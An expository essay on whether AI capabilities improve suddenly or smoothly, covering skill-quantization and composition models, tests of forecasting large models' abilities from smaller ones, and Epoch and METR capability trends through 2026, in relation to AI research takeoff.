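Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are elementary and that their results may not extend to more sophisticated abilities. Copying a string took a few attention heads, but carrying out a research project presumably takes many separate skills, and no experiment of this kind has tested whether models would gain those skills at the same time.

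## How sudden gains in single skills add up to a smooth average

Branwen guessed that the smooth loss curve is a sum of hundreds or thousands of S-shaped ones. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a mathematical model of this kind in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. If the model is right, single skills can jump often while overall ability climbs steadily, and overall ability jumps only if many skills jump at the same time.

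### Many separate skills

Michaud and colleagues assume that what a network learns comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A piece might be a single fact or the skill of continuing a numbered sequence. The network either has a piece or lacks it, and it learns the most useful pieces first. They also assume that usefulness follows a power law, with the share of predictions that need the kth piece proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is positive.

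A power law in the loss follows in a few steps. Suppose each prediction needs just one skill, and its loss is b if the network lacks that skill and a if it has it. After learning the first n skills, the network has an average loss of

loss = a + (b − a) × (share of predictions that need a skill beyond the nth)

Take α = 1, so that the shares fall as 1/k². Adding up 1/k² for every k beyond n gives about 1/n, so a network with ten times as many skills has about a tenth as much avoidable loss left. For other values of α the sum is about 1/(α × n^α), which gives

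loss − a ∝ n^(−α)

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, and the avoidable loss is a power law in model size too. The individual jumps are too small to see in the average because the later skills are rarely used. With α = 1, fewer than one prediction in a million depends on the thousandth skill.

Michaud and colleagues first tested this on 500 artificial puzzles. In each one, the network had to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of ones. The most common puzzle appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. As the researchers added data or widened the network, the average loss fell smoothly, but the network learned each puzzle rather suddenly, roughly in order of frequency. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but not that language has the same structure, because the researchers built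 the separate skills and the power law in their frequencies into the data.

Their results on real language models are less clear. Across six Pythia models, the loss followed a power law in model size with an exponent of 0.083. By the formula, a hundred times as many skills would then remove only about a third of the avoidable loss. A seventh, larger model didn't fit the power law, and they left it out of the estimate. The loss on some individual tokens dropped at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes.

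Michaud and colleagues can explain the gradual cases by supposing that those predictions draw on several skills. They concede that smooth underlying learning might be a simpler explanation, and say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn comes in discrete pieces. They also trained only one model of each size, so some of the sharp drops may be due to chance.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also tested its prediction about how often each skill is needed. It took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and grouped them by which parameter changes would improve each prediction, assuming that tokens with similar changes rely on the same skill. When the groups were ranked by size, their sizes fell as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 implied by the loss curve. The paper puts the uncertainty at 0.2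 or more, so the two figures agree, but such a wide margin made the test easy to pass.

A smooth loss curve is weak evidence for this model, because other assumptions lead to the same curve. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives a power law without assuming that skill frequencies follow one. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) writes that several incompatible idealized models may fit the same phenomenon.

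### Tasks that need several skills

Most useful tasks need more than one skill. If a task needs k skills, and the model applies each one successfully with its own independent probability s, then

chance of success ≈ s₁ × s₂ × … × s_k

The formula for a ten-token answer also multiplied ten chances, but they were all the same. Here each chance belongs to a different skill, and the skills may improve at different times, so one weak skill can hold back the whole task. If nine skills work 95% of the time and the tenth works 10% of the time, the task succeeds 6% of the time. Once the tenth also reaches 95%, the task succeeds 60% of the time.

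Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained a small image generator on large and small circles and triangles in red and blue, but never showed it a small blue triangle. It learned shape and size early and color late. For a small blue triangle, the product of the probabilities of getting the shape, size and color right stayed low, then rose suddenly at around the fortieth pass through the data. The average of the three rose smoothly. Okawa and colleagues call the smooth curve deceptive, which seems fair, because the average gives partial credit for wrong images such as a small red triangle.

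They also give a toy formula for how such a task develops during training. If a model has a chance p of learning each skill at every step, and never forgets one, the chance that it has all k skills after t steps is (1 − (1 − p)^t)^k. With p at 1%:

| Training steps | One skill | Five skills | Twenty skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 200 | 87% | 49% | 6% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% | 37% |
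| 400 | 98% | 91% | 70% |
| 500 | 99% | 97% | 88% |

The task that needs twenty skills starts improving late, then takes about 300 steps to go from 10% to 90%, compared with about 220 for a single skill. Its rise looks steep on a logarithmic axis because those 300 steps multiply the training time by only 2.4, while the single skill's rise multiplies it by 22.

The difference could matter in practice because scaling graphs usually have logarithmic axes and developers increase compute by multiplying it. If the same formula applied to training compute, and compute grew fivefold a year, the rise would take nearly two years for the single skill and about six months for the task that needs twenty skills. But Okawa and colleagues derived the formula for training time, and they warn against applying their results directly to large models.

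Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, expect slower gains. They assume each piece of text requires a few randomly chosen skills, and they measure competence by the share of comprehension questions a model answers correctly. They also assume a published scaling law in which ten times the parameters and ten times the data roughly halve the avoidable loss. Under these assumptions, they prove that scaling both up tenfold makes a model at least as competent at pairs of skills as it was at single skills. Scaling both up tenfold again makes it at least that competent at groups of four.

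Their bound doesn't use the product formula but is consistent with it. If the error rate on a single skill falls from 10% to 2.5%, the success rate on a task that needs four such skills rises to 0.975⁴, or 90%. The rise is slow because the errors shrink slowly. Each tenfold scale-up of this kind takes a hundred times the compute, or nearly three years. Arora and Goyal think "slow emergence" is the more accurate name.

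A slow rise in ability can still extend across many tasks. With 10,000 skills, there are about 10³² ways to choose eight in order, far more than any training text could contain. Arora and Goyal argue that a model could become competent at most of these combinations without having seen them, so a vast number of tasks that combine skills could improve over the same period.

Both accounts imply that a model should learn the parts of a task before the whole. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested this on real language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using checkpoints saved during training. One composed task, turning "run" into "RUNNING", combines adding "-ing" with changing to capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the models learned the composed task no earlier than its parts. In 19 they learned it before one part, and in three before both,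 so either the models sometimes found another way to do the task or the measurements were noisy.

Liu and colleagues also found that models learn the tasks in a similar order, even when their training data differ. The average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. This fits the idea that models learn skills in a common sequence, but the agreement fell substantially when Liu and colleagues defined learning relative to each model's own best score.

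### Narrow and broad jumps

In a narrow jump, a model suddenly gains one skill or a few related skills. In a broad jump, a large share of its skills improve at once. A model can have hundreds of narrow jumps without a broad one, as an illustration with invented numbers shows.

Suppose there are a thousand skills, and each appears abruptly when training compute passes its own threshold. The thresholds are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over eight orders of magnitude. A hundredfold step in compute covers two of the eight, so it brings about 250 new skills. If the thresholds are independent, the standard deviation is

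√(1,000 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 14

so most hundredfold steps bring between 236 and 264. Anyone who watches a single skill sees it go from absent to present, while anyone who counts skills sees steady growth. At fivefold growth in compute, that is about 87 new skills a year.

Now suppose that 300 of the skills are missing only one component, the same one for each, and that the model gains it during the third hundredfold step.

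| Hundredfold step in compute | New skills if all are independent | New skills if 300 share a component |
|---|---|---|
| First | 250 | 175 |
| Second | 250 | 175 |
| Third | 250 | 475 |
| Fourth | 250 | 175 |

The total now jumps as well, and more abruptly than the table suggests, because all 300 skills appear at a single point within the third step. In practice, the skills would probably need other things besides the component. If those other requirements were also spread evenly over the eight orders of magnitude, and the component appeared halfway through, about 150 skills would appear at once and the rest would follow gradually. If the component appeared later, more skills would appear at once.

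The even spacing is a simplification. In the quantization model, the number of skills grows in proportion to model size, so later steps add many more skills, each rarer in text. But the arithmetic still shows why Wei's list of 137 isn't enough to determine whether broad jumps happen, because we would expect a long list of narrow jumps if the skills were independent.

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) offer a reason a shared component might appear suddenly. They trained transformers on an artificial language with rules about grammar and about which things can have which properties. For example, a man can walk but a telephone can't. Once a model had learned these general rules, its performance on several narrower tasks suddenly began to improve.

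Lubana and colleagues compare this to percolation, the study of how separate links join points into a connected network. If links are added at random between many points, only small clusters form while the average point has less than one link. Soon after the average passes one, a single large cluster forms, and at an average of two links per point it contains about 80% of the points. In the artificial language, the points are things and properties. Lubana and colleagues report that the percolation model predicts how the threshold moves when they change the structure of the data. Their work adds to the quantization model a way for many skills to depend on one another, but their evidence comes from an artificial language.

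A large enough broad jump would bend the curve of average performance. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Caballero and colleagues describe such curves as power-law segments that meet at smooth or sharp breaks. With one break, the error y at scale x is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁ × f)

The part of the error above a falls with exponent c₀ well below scale d and with exponent c₀ + c₁ well above it. A smaller f makes the bend sharper. Caballero and colleagues report that their formula extrapolates real scaling curves quite accurately. But with enough breaks it can fit any smooth curve, and a sharp break beyond the largest tested model may be undetectable in the data. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) describes these extrapolations as inherently uncertain. The formula also doesn't explain why a bend occurs, so it can't show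 whether many skills depended on the same missing component.

### A shared bottleneck in AI research

The skills that matter for takeoff are the ones used in AI research, such as writing code, choosing experiments and noticing that a result is wrong. If these skills improve separately, many narrow jumps could add up to steady progress in research. But if they all depend on one component that models still lack, they could improve together once models gain it. Yudkowsky's "core of generality" would be such a component, and he thinks humans have it.

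Research ability could also jump without a sudden gain across many skills. By the product formula, a system with every research skill except one would fail at most projects, then succeed at many once it gained that skill. But people could supply the missing skill until then, so a laboratory's output would probably start to rise before the system could work alone.

There is some evidence that language models use the same components for different tasks. Induction heads help with many kinds of text and form abruptly during training, and Lubana and colleagues count in-context learning as emergent in their sense because it improves several tasks at once. However, Baherwani and colleagues found that even different prompts for the same copying task relied mostly on different attention heads. PaLM's average score on 58 BIG-Bench tasks also rose smoothly with scale, though only three model sizes were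 compared.

Liu and colleagues see signs that combining skills is a bottleneck. They predicted a composed task's accuracy curve during training from the curves of tasks that the model represents similarly internally. When they used only simple tasks for the prediction, the average error grew in all nine models, by a mean of 13.5 percentage points of accuracy. They infer that composed tasks have something in common beyond their parts. But leaving out the composed tasks also removes the most similar examples, which could make the predictions worse even if there is no bottleneck. In two of the nine models, simple tasks alone predicted the shape of the curves slightly better than when composed tasks were included.

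They also cite statistical studies that trace scores on many tasks to a few underlying abilities. In one study, three abilities (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling) explain the differences among 29 models on 27 tasks. This makes it plausible that many skills improve together, but it doesn't show that they jump together, because scores would also be correlated if models got gradually better at everything as they were scaled up.

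These studies cover general benchmarks and exercises as simple as changing a word to capitals, so they provide little evidence about research skills. A more direct test would be to score each skill that a research project requires at many checkpoints of one large model, and look for groups of skills that start to improve at the same point.

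## Tests of predicting a large model's abilities from smaller ones

If developers could forecast a steep gain two years ahead, they would at least have time to prepare. Berti and colleagues point out that, under the definition Wei and colleagues proposed, an ability is emergent only if nobody could have predicted it by extending a scaling law from smaller models. Several groups have tested such predictions, which were much more accurate for broad averages than for single abilities.

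### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes two forecasts about GPT-4 based on smaller models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute, an unusually large gap in scale.

The first forecast was for the loss on a collection of OpenAI's own computer code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI made it shortly after GPT-4's training began, using the curve

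loss = a × C^b + c

where C is training compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain however much compute one used. OpenAI reports that the curve predicted the final loss very accurately, but it puts no number on the error.

The second forecast was for HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. The score is the pass rate, which gives no credit for a program that almost works. OpenAI took its logarithm and fitted

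average of −ln(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Using the logarithm of the pass rate makes small successes useful for prediction. Suppose a model with 1/100,000 of the target's compute passes 1% of the time on some group of problems, and a model with 1/1,000 passes 10%. Then −ln(pass rate) halves, from 4.6 to 2.3, over a hundredfold increase in compute. If it keeps halving with each hundredfold increase, it reaches 0.81 at the target's compute, which is a pass rate of 44%. If the 1% had been rounded down to zero, there would be less reason to expect this.

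OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training finished. It says its prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, because it couldn't estimate a pass rate for models that almost never succeed. Those are the problems where a new ability could appear. Something like this happened on the programming site LeetCode, where GPT-3.5 solved none of 45 hard problems and GPT-4 solved three. OpenAI's method can't forecast results on such problems unless the smaller models solve each one at least once in many tries.

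Extrapolating from smaller models would have given the wrong prediction for another task, "hindsight neglect". In this task, someone takes a bet with bad odds and happens to win, and the model must judge whether taking the bet was a good decision. The task came from a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the decline. OpenAI gives this as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict.

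### Averages and single tasks

In 2024 David Owen fitted curves to the benchmark scores of public models from several developers, and found that averages over many tasks were easier to predict than single tasks. One reason is that independent errors partly cancel. If forecasts for 25 tasks are each typically off by 20 points, a forecast for their average is typically off by 20 / √25 = 4 points. Shared errors don't cancel, so if better training data raises every score 10 points above its forecast, the average will also be 10 points above its forecast.

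An accurate forecast of average performance can also miss a jump in the ability that matters. If the score on one task out of 50 goes from 0% to 100%, the average rises by only two percentage points.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. Only 18 (39%) followed a simple trend, meaning that performance was close to a straight line after a standard transformation of the loss. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend, or followed an S-shaped curve. Only the S-shaped group resembles the jumps on Wei's list, so these 28 tasks are evidence more of unpredictability than of sudden gains.

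Small changes in the set-up could reverse a result. To compare models trained on different text, researchers measure each model's loss on the same validation text. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama, on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. When they used C4 as the validation text, the RedPajama models seemed to improve faster. When they used a collection of computer code instead, the C4 models did.

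They also compared ten tasks that a second group had tested on its own models. Performance on Commonsense QA rose and fell with scale in Gadre's study but followed a clean trend in the second group's, where the questions had more answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. Some of the original 46 tasks that showed no trend might also show one over a wider range, so the 39% figure could be an underestimate. But a curve that fits existing models well may still fail to predict how the next model performs.

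### Why multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict

On a multiple-choice test, a model can become steadily more likely to produce the right answer without choosing it more often, because its choice also depends on how likely it is to produce the wrong options. In this invented example, the question has three options and A is right. The probabilities don't add up to 100% because the model also gives some probability to other text.

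| Model | A (right) | B | C | A's share of the three | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 12% | 3% | 40% | B, wrong |
| Medium | 20% | 25% | 5% | 40% | B, wrong |
| Large, first possibility | 40% | 30% | 10% | 50% | A, right |
| Large, second possibility | 40% | 45% | 5% | 44% | B, wrong |

The probability of A doubles at each step, and a forecaster could predict the large model's 40% exactly. But whether the model answers correctly still depends on whether B receives 30% or 45%.

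In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured this effect in five model families on 12 benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a science exam, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the logarithm of the right answer's probability. Only 40% of questions passed that threshold when the score was the right answer's share of the probability given to the listed options. The correlation with compute was weaker still when the score was accuracy.

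Using the Brier score didn't restore the lost predictability, although jumps had disappeared under that score in the 2023 paper on scoring. A score can change smoothly with the model's probabilities and still be hard to predict from compute.

Schaeffer and colleagues say that averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, accuracy changes only if one of them was close in probability to the right answer, so there is no reason to expect such shifts to cancel out. They suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on each question separately. This would be difficult, because the probabilities of wrong options can differ by several orders of magnitude between questions where the right answer is equally probable.

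Forecasting becomes easier once a model is good at the task. If the right option has more than half of the probability given to the listed options, no wrong option can have a higher probability. This explanation applies only to multiple-choice tests, not to tasks like addition, where the model writes its own answer.

### Predicting from many models at once

Pooling models from different developers fills the gaps between model sizes, but some developers get more ability than others from the same compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) therefore uses measured ability in place of compute. It draws on standard benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families. Three combinations of these scores accounted for about 97% of the variation between models. The first, a weighted average of all the benchmarks, accounted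 for nearly 80% alone, and within each family it rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of compute.

They then predicted success on harder tasks by assuming that

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃

where p is the success rate and the S terms are a model's three ability scores. This gives an S-shaped curve. If each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of success by four, for example, accuracy goes from 2% to 8%, 25% and 57%.

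Ruan and colleagues report that several supposedly emergent abilities followed such curves and were predictable from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. They also predicted GPT-4's performance on tests of multi-step tasks from a curve fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5.

The GPT-4 prediction was only partly a forecast, because it used GPT-4's own scores on simpler benchmarks, which nobody had before the model existed. It relied on those scores because OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4's compute. The result shows that performance on complex tasks is closely tied to performance on simple ones, which is evidence against a hidden jump in the complex tasks alone. To forecast a model that doesn't exist yet, researchers would first have to predict its ability scores from compute, and any error in those scores would carry over to the forecast.

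### Abilities that the small models lack

Prediction is hardest when every existing model only guesses at a task. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) shows how to get some information from such models by finetuning them, which means training them further on examples of the task. Finetuning lets weaker models rise above chance, and the more examples the researchers used, the weaker a model could be and still improve.

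They therefore finetuned small models on different numbers of examples, and recorded the loss on ordinary text at which performance began to rise. They fitted the curve

threshold loss = k × (ln D)^α + c

where D is the number of finetuning examples, and extended it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. To fit it, they used partly trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model called OpenLLaMA, nearly all of which performed at chance without finetuning. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions then showed where the threshold really was.

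The researchers counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true threshold loss. The table shows how far ahead in compute they could forecast successfully, and the equivalent time if compute grows fivefold a year.

| Task | Furthest successful forecast | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times the compute | 11 months |
| Grade-school math problems | 3.9 times | 10 months |
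| Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times | 6 months |
| Commonsense questions | 1.9 times | 5 months |

An error of 0.1 corresponds to a large difference in model size. For Llama 2, Snell and colleagues estimate that lowering the loss by about 0.15 would take a model with 325 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. At that rate, lowering it by 0.1 takes almost three times the parameters. The forecasts that used all of the small models' data were well within the limit, but the furthest forecasts used less data. On the math problems, one forecast narrowly failed even though another made from weaker models had succeeded.

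The researchers also chose four tasks on which they knew larger models had improved. This tests whether the method predicts the right threshold when there is one, but not how often it would falsely predict one.

The researchers made one forecast that they couldn't check. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. They predicted that performance would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion, but Llama 2 has no model that large.

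The method predicts where improvement begins but gives little information about how steep it will be afterward. It also requires a known task with plenty of examples to train on. Snell and colleagues warn that finetuning may work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as those of an AI agent. AI research is presumably such a task.

### Very small experiments

In the newest work, *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied how small the experiments can be. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with 268 million. These are eight times larger than the largest models used for fitting, and would take about 60 times the compute if data grows in proportion. That is close to the estimated increase in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

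The laws predicted the larger models' loss well, but only after a thorough search for good hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. When the researchers tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models are especially sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, about 8% of random combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28% at 134 million. So a poorly tuned small model could make the gain from a larger one look much bigger than it is.

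Extrapolating further caused trouble even with good tuning. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same kind of law to separate samples of runs. The curves agreed near the data and then spread apart, mainly because each gave a different estimate of the loss that no amount of scale would remove. Two invented curves show why:

- first curve: loss = 1 + 3 × C^(−0.088)
- second curve: loss = 2 + 2 × C^(−0.151)

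As compute rises from 1 to 100, both curves fall from 4 to 3 and never differ by more than about 0.04. They differ by 0.16 when compute reaches 10,000 and by 0.36 when it reaches 1,000,000.

Assumptions about the minimum loss can change which design looks better for a large model. The researchers compared two designs that differ in where the network rescales its internal values. The second seemed to overtake the first at sizes beyond those tested if each design had its own minimum loss, but the first stayed ahead if both had the same minimum. The data near the tested sizes weren't enough to determine which assumption was right.

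Even a perfect forecast of a large model's loss wouldn't show which abilities the model will have. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they were trained on the same data. They say that small experiments are of limited use for predicting large-scale results when the data changes. Developers often change the data between generations, as Google did between LaMDA and PaLM.

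### How far to trust a hundredfold extrapolation

Developers can reasonably extrapolate average loss across a hundredfold increase in compute if they keep the data and training method the same and tune the small models thoroughly. OpenAI's forecast covered at least a thousandfold increase. Forecasting an average score over many benchmarks is riskier, because it also depends on how loss translates into scores, but it is still much more reliable than forecasting the score on any one task.

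If small models can already do a task occasionally, and researchers run enough tests to measure the low success rate, they can sometimes forecast performance on it at a hundred times the compute. This worked for most of OpenAI's groups of programming problems, but it may fail elsewhere, since fewer than half of the 46 tasks followed a simple trend. If the small models only guess, there is no good evidence that a forecast that far ahead works. The best result so far is a forecast to 4.3 times the compute, or about 11 months of growth, whereas a hundredfold increase takes nearly three years.

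Someone who finds a trend after the fact can choose the curve, the score and the tasks after seeing the results, so the trend doesn't count as a prediction. If they try ten kinds of curve and each has an independent 20% chance of fitting by luck, there is an 89% chance that at least one will fit. The power law that matched GPT-3's three-digit addition has this weakness, since anyone who fits it today already knows the result. The fit is some evidence that the ability improved smoothly, but not that forecasters at the time would have picked the right curve.

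Snell and colleagues ran a stricter test by hiding the larger models' results while fitting the curve, though they still chose tasks whose outcome they knew. The strictest test is a forecast recorded before the model exists. OpenAI's coding forecast comes close, by its own account, and Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas to check them against later models. In 2023 OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before training large models. For the takeoff question, the most useful predictions would cover research tasks that current models nearly always fail.

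## The record of leading models from GPT-2 to 2026

OpenAI's GPT-3 has almost the same design as GPT-2 but is roughly a hundred times larger. Comparing the two is therefore closer to a clean experiment on scale than comparing GPT-3 with GPT-4, which was trained with more compute.

One ability that impressed people in GPT-3, writing news articles that pass as human, had improved gradually with model size. Brown and colleagues asked people to judge whether a human or a model had written a short news article. Readers were right 76% of the time when the smallest GPT-3 model wrote the articles, 62% for a model with 1.3 billion parameters (slightly smaller than GPT-2), and 52% for the full GPT-3, which is close to guessing. This gradual improvement fits Christiano's reading of GPT-3, although the model's arithmetic fits Yudkowsky's.

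Other developers reported MMLU scores between GPT-3's 44% and GPT-4's 86%, so the step to GPT-4 looks like a jump only if one compares those two models alone. DeepMind reported 60% for Gopher in December 2021 and 68% for Chinchilla the following March, and Google reported 75% for a further-trained version of PaLM in October 2022. A straight line from GPT-3 to that version of PaLM gives about 80% for March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, so GPT-4 was about half a year ahead of the trend.

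GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 in more than compute. For example, OpenAI used human ratings to shape GPT-4's answers, but reported that this barely affected its average exam score, which was 73.7% before that stage and 74.0% after. Most of GPT-4's ability at exams seems to have come from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Single benchmarks are a poor way to follow progress over many years, because leading models tend to reach the top of each one within one to three years, as Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* points out. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many tests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* puts the number at nearly 40. The index uses the approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which

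expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how steeply scores rise. Epoch AI estimates all three from a large table of results with many gaps, and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.2. A model at 130 on the index would score 12% on it, a model at 140 would score 50%, and a model at 150 would score 88%. Leading models have recently gained about 14 points a year, so their benchmark score would rise from 12% to 88% in about 17 months while the index rises steadily.

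These are some of the scores in Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend*, which uses data from September 1, 2026:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1 to 128.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.8 | 132.2 to 139.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
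| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9 to 139.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Scores shift slightly between editions of the index. Another edition has GPT-4 at 125.8 and o1-preview at 135.9.

The index can't show whether GPT-4 was a jump when it came out, because the standard data has, in Epoch AI's view, no truly leading model from before GPT-4 to compare it with. *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* extends the scores back to December 2021, but Epoch AI warns that those from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

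Later scores do suggest that GPT-4 was early. Nearly a year passed before Claude 3 Opus beat it, by only 0.3 points. Epoch AI's trend line for models without special training in reasoning rises by 6 points a year, and GPT-4 was about half a year ahead of it. That agrees with the estimate from MMLU, though the uncertainty in GPT-4's score is larger than its lead over the trend.

### GPT-4.5 and more pretraining

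In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it called its largest model so far. OpenAI had improved the model mainly through more pretraining, but didn't publish its size or how much compute it used. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since left, wrote at the time that each increase of 0.5 in the version number meant roughly ten times the pretraining compute.

GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, higher than any earlier model without reasoning training and about four months ahead of the trend for such models. So the extra pretraining seems to have helped, but it didn't produce a jump. GPT-4.5 scored below OpenAI's reasoning models, including the smaller o3-mini, which was released four weeks earlier and scored 141.5. Within seven weeks of GPT-4.5's release, OpenAI also had a much cheaper model without reasoning training, GPT-4.1, that scored 137.5.

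If Karpathy's figure is right, GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, well short of a hundredfold increase. The comparison also understates what pretraining can contribute, because developers can later add reasoning training to a larger pretrained model too.

### The step to reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the models learn to write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

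The step to o1-preview looks very large against the pace since GPT-4:

- pace from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 3.8 points in 1.27 years, or 3.0 points a year
- step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-preview: 5.8 points, or 1.9 years at that pace

That is nearly two years of progress in 12 weeks. If one subtracts the 12 weeks, o1-preview was 1.7 years ahead of the trend.

But a trend drawn through two models depends heavily on which two are chosen. GPT-4 was above Epoch AI's longer trend line and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about a point below it, so progress between them looks unusually slow. The longer line predicts a score of 132.6 on the day o1-preview came out, which puts the model only half a year ahead. Its score was also within the line's 90% prediction range, which reached almost 138. The full o1 model, released three months later, was more clearly ahead. It was 1.3 years ahead of the same line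 and well outside the range.

OpenAI announced no increase in size with either model, and there is some evidence that size wasn't the cause. OpenAI released o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper reasoning model, on the same day as o1-preview. o1-mini scored 136.6, slightly above o1-preview, although the two intervals overlap almost completely.

Reasoning models can also improve by using more compute to answer. In a chart OpenAI published when it announced o1, accuracy on a competition math exam rose from roughly 20% to 80% as the compute used to answer increased about a hundredfold. The rise was fairly steady on a logarithmic axis. But a customer can buy much of that increase at once, without waiting for a larger model, so the gain can still arrive suddenly.

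### Faster progress since 2024

The speedup after 2024 is better documented than any single jump. The best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes this as a 90% acceleration. When Epoch AI separated the models by type instead of by date, it found a rise of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others.

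Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the acceleration in three of the four measures it checked. The exception is WeirdML V2, in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. It also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change.

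Reasoning training probably explains much of the faster pace, but other changes in 2024 may have contributed. According to *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, the faster pace began around February or March 2024, at least six months before o1-preview, and several models without built-in reasoning are already on the faster trend. Epoch AI dates the change later, to April for its own index and to October for the time horizons that METR measures.

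Since then progress has been fast and even. No model that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026 was more than about six weeks ahead of the 14-point line, partly because Epoch AI fitted the line to those same models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra later, in September 2026, so it is a fairer test. Epoch AI has published scores of 166 and 167 for it, and the line gives 165.3, so Astra was at most about six weeks ahead.

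The average combines uneven results. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored a record 170 on the math tests alone. On the software engineering tests it scored 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 167.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can do. It introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). For most of the tasks, METR pays skilled people to do them and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which one can write as

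chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because a model has a 50% chance of success when t equals h. If b is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon has an 80% chance at half-hour tasks and a 20% chance at eight-hour ones.

*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives a time horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. METR's January 2026 table gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5.

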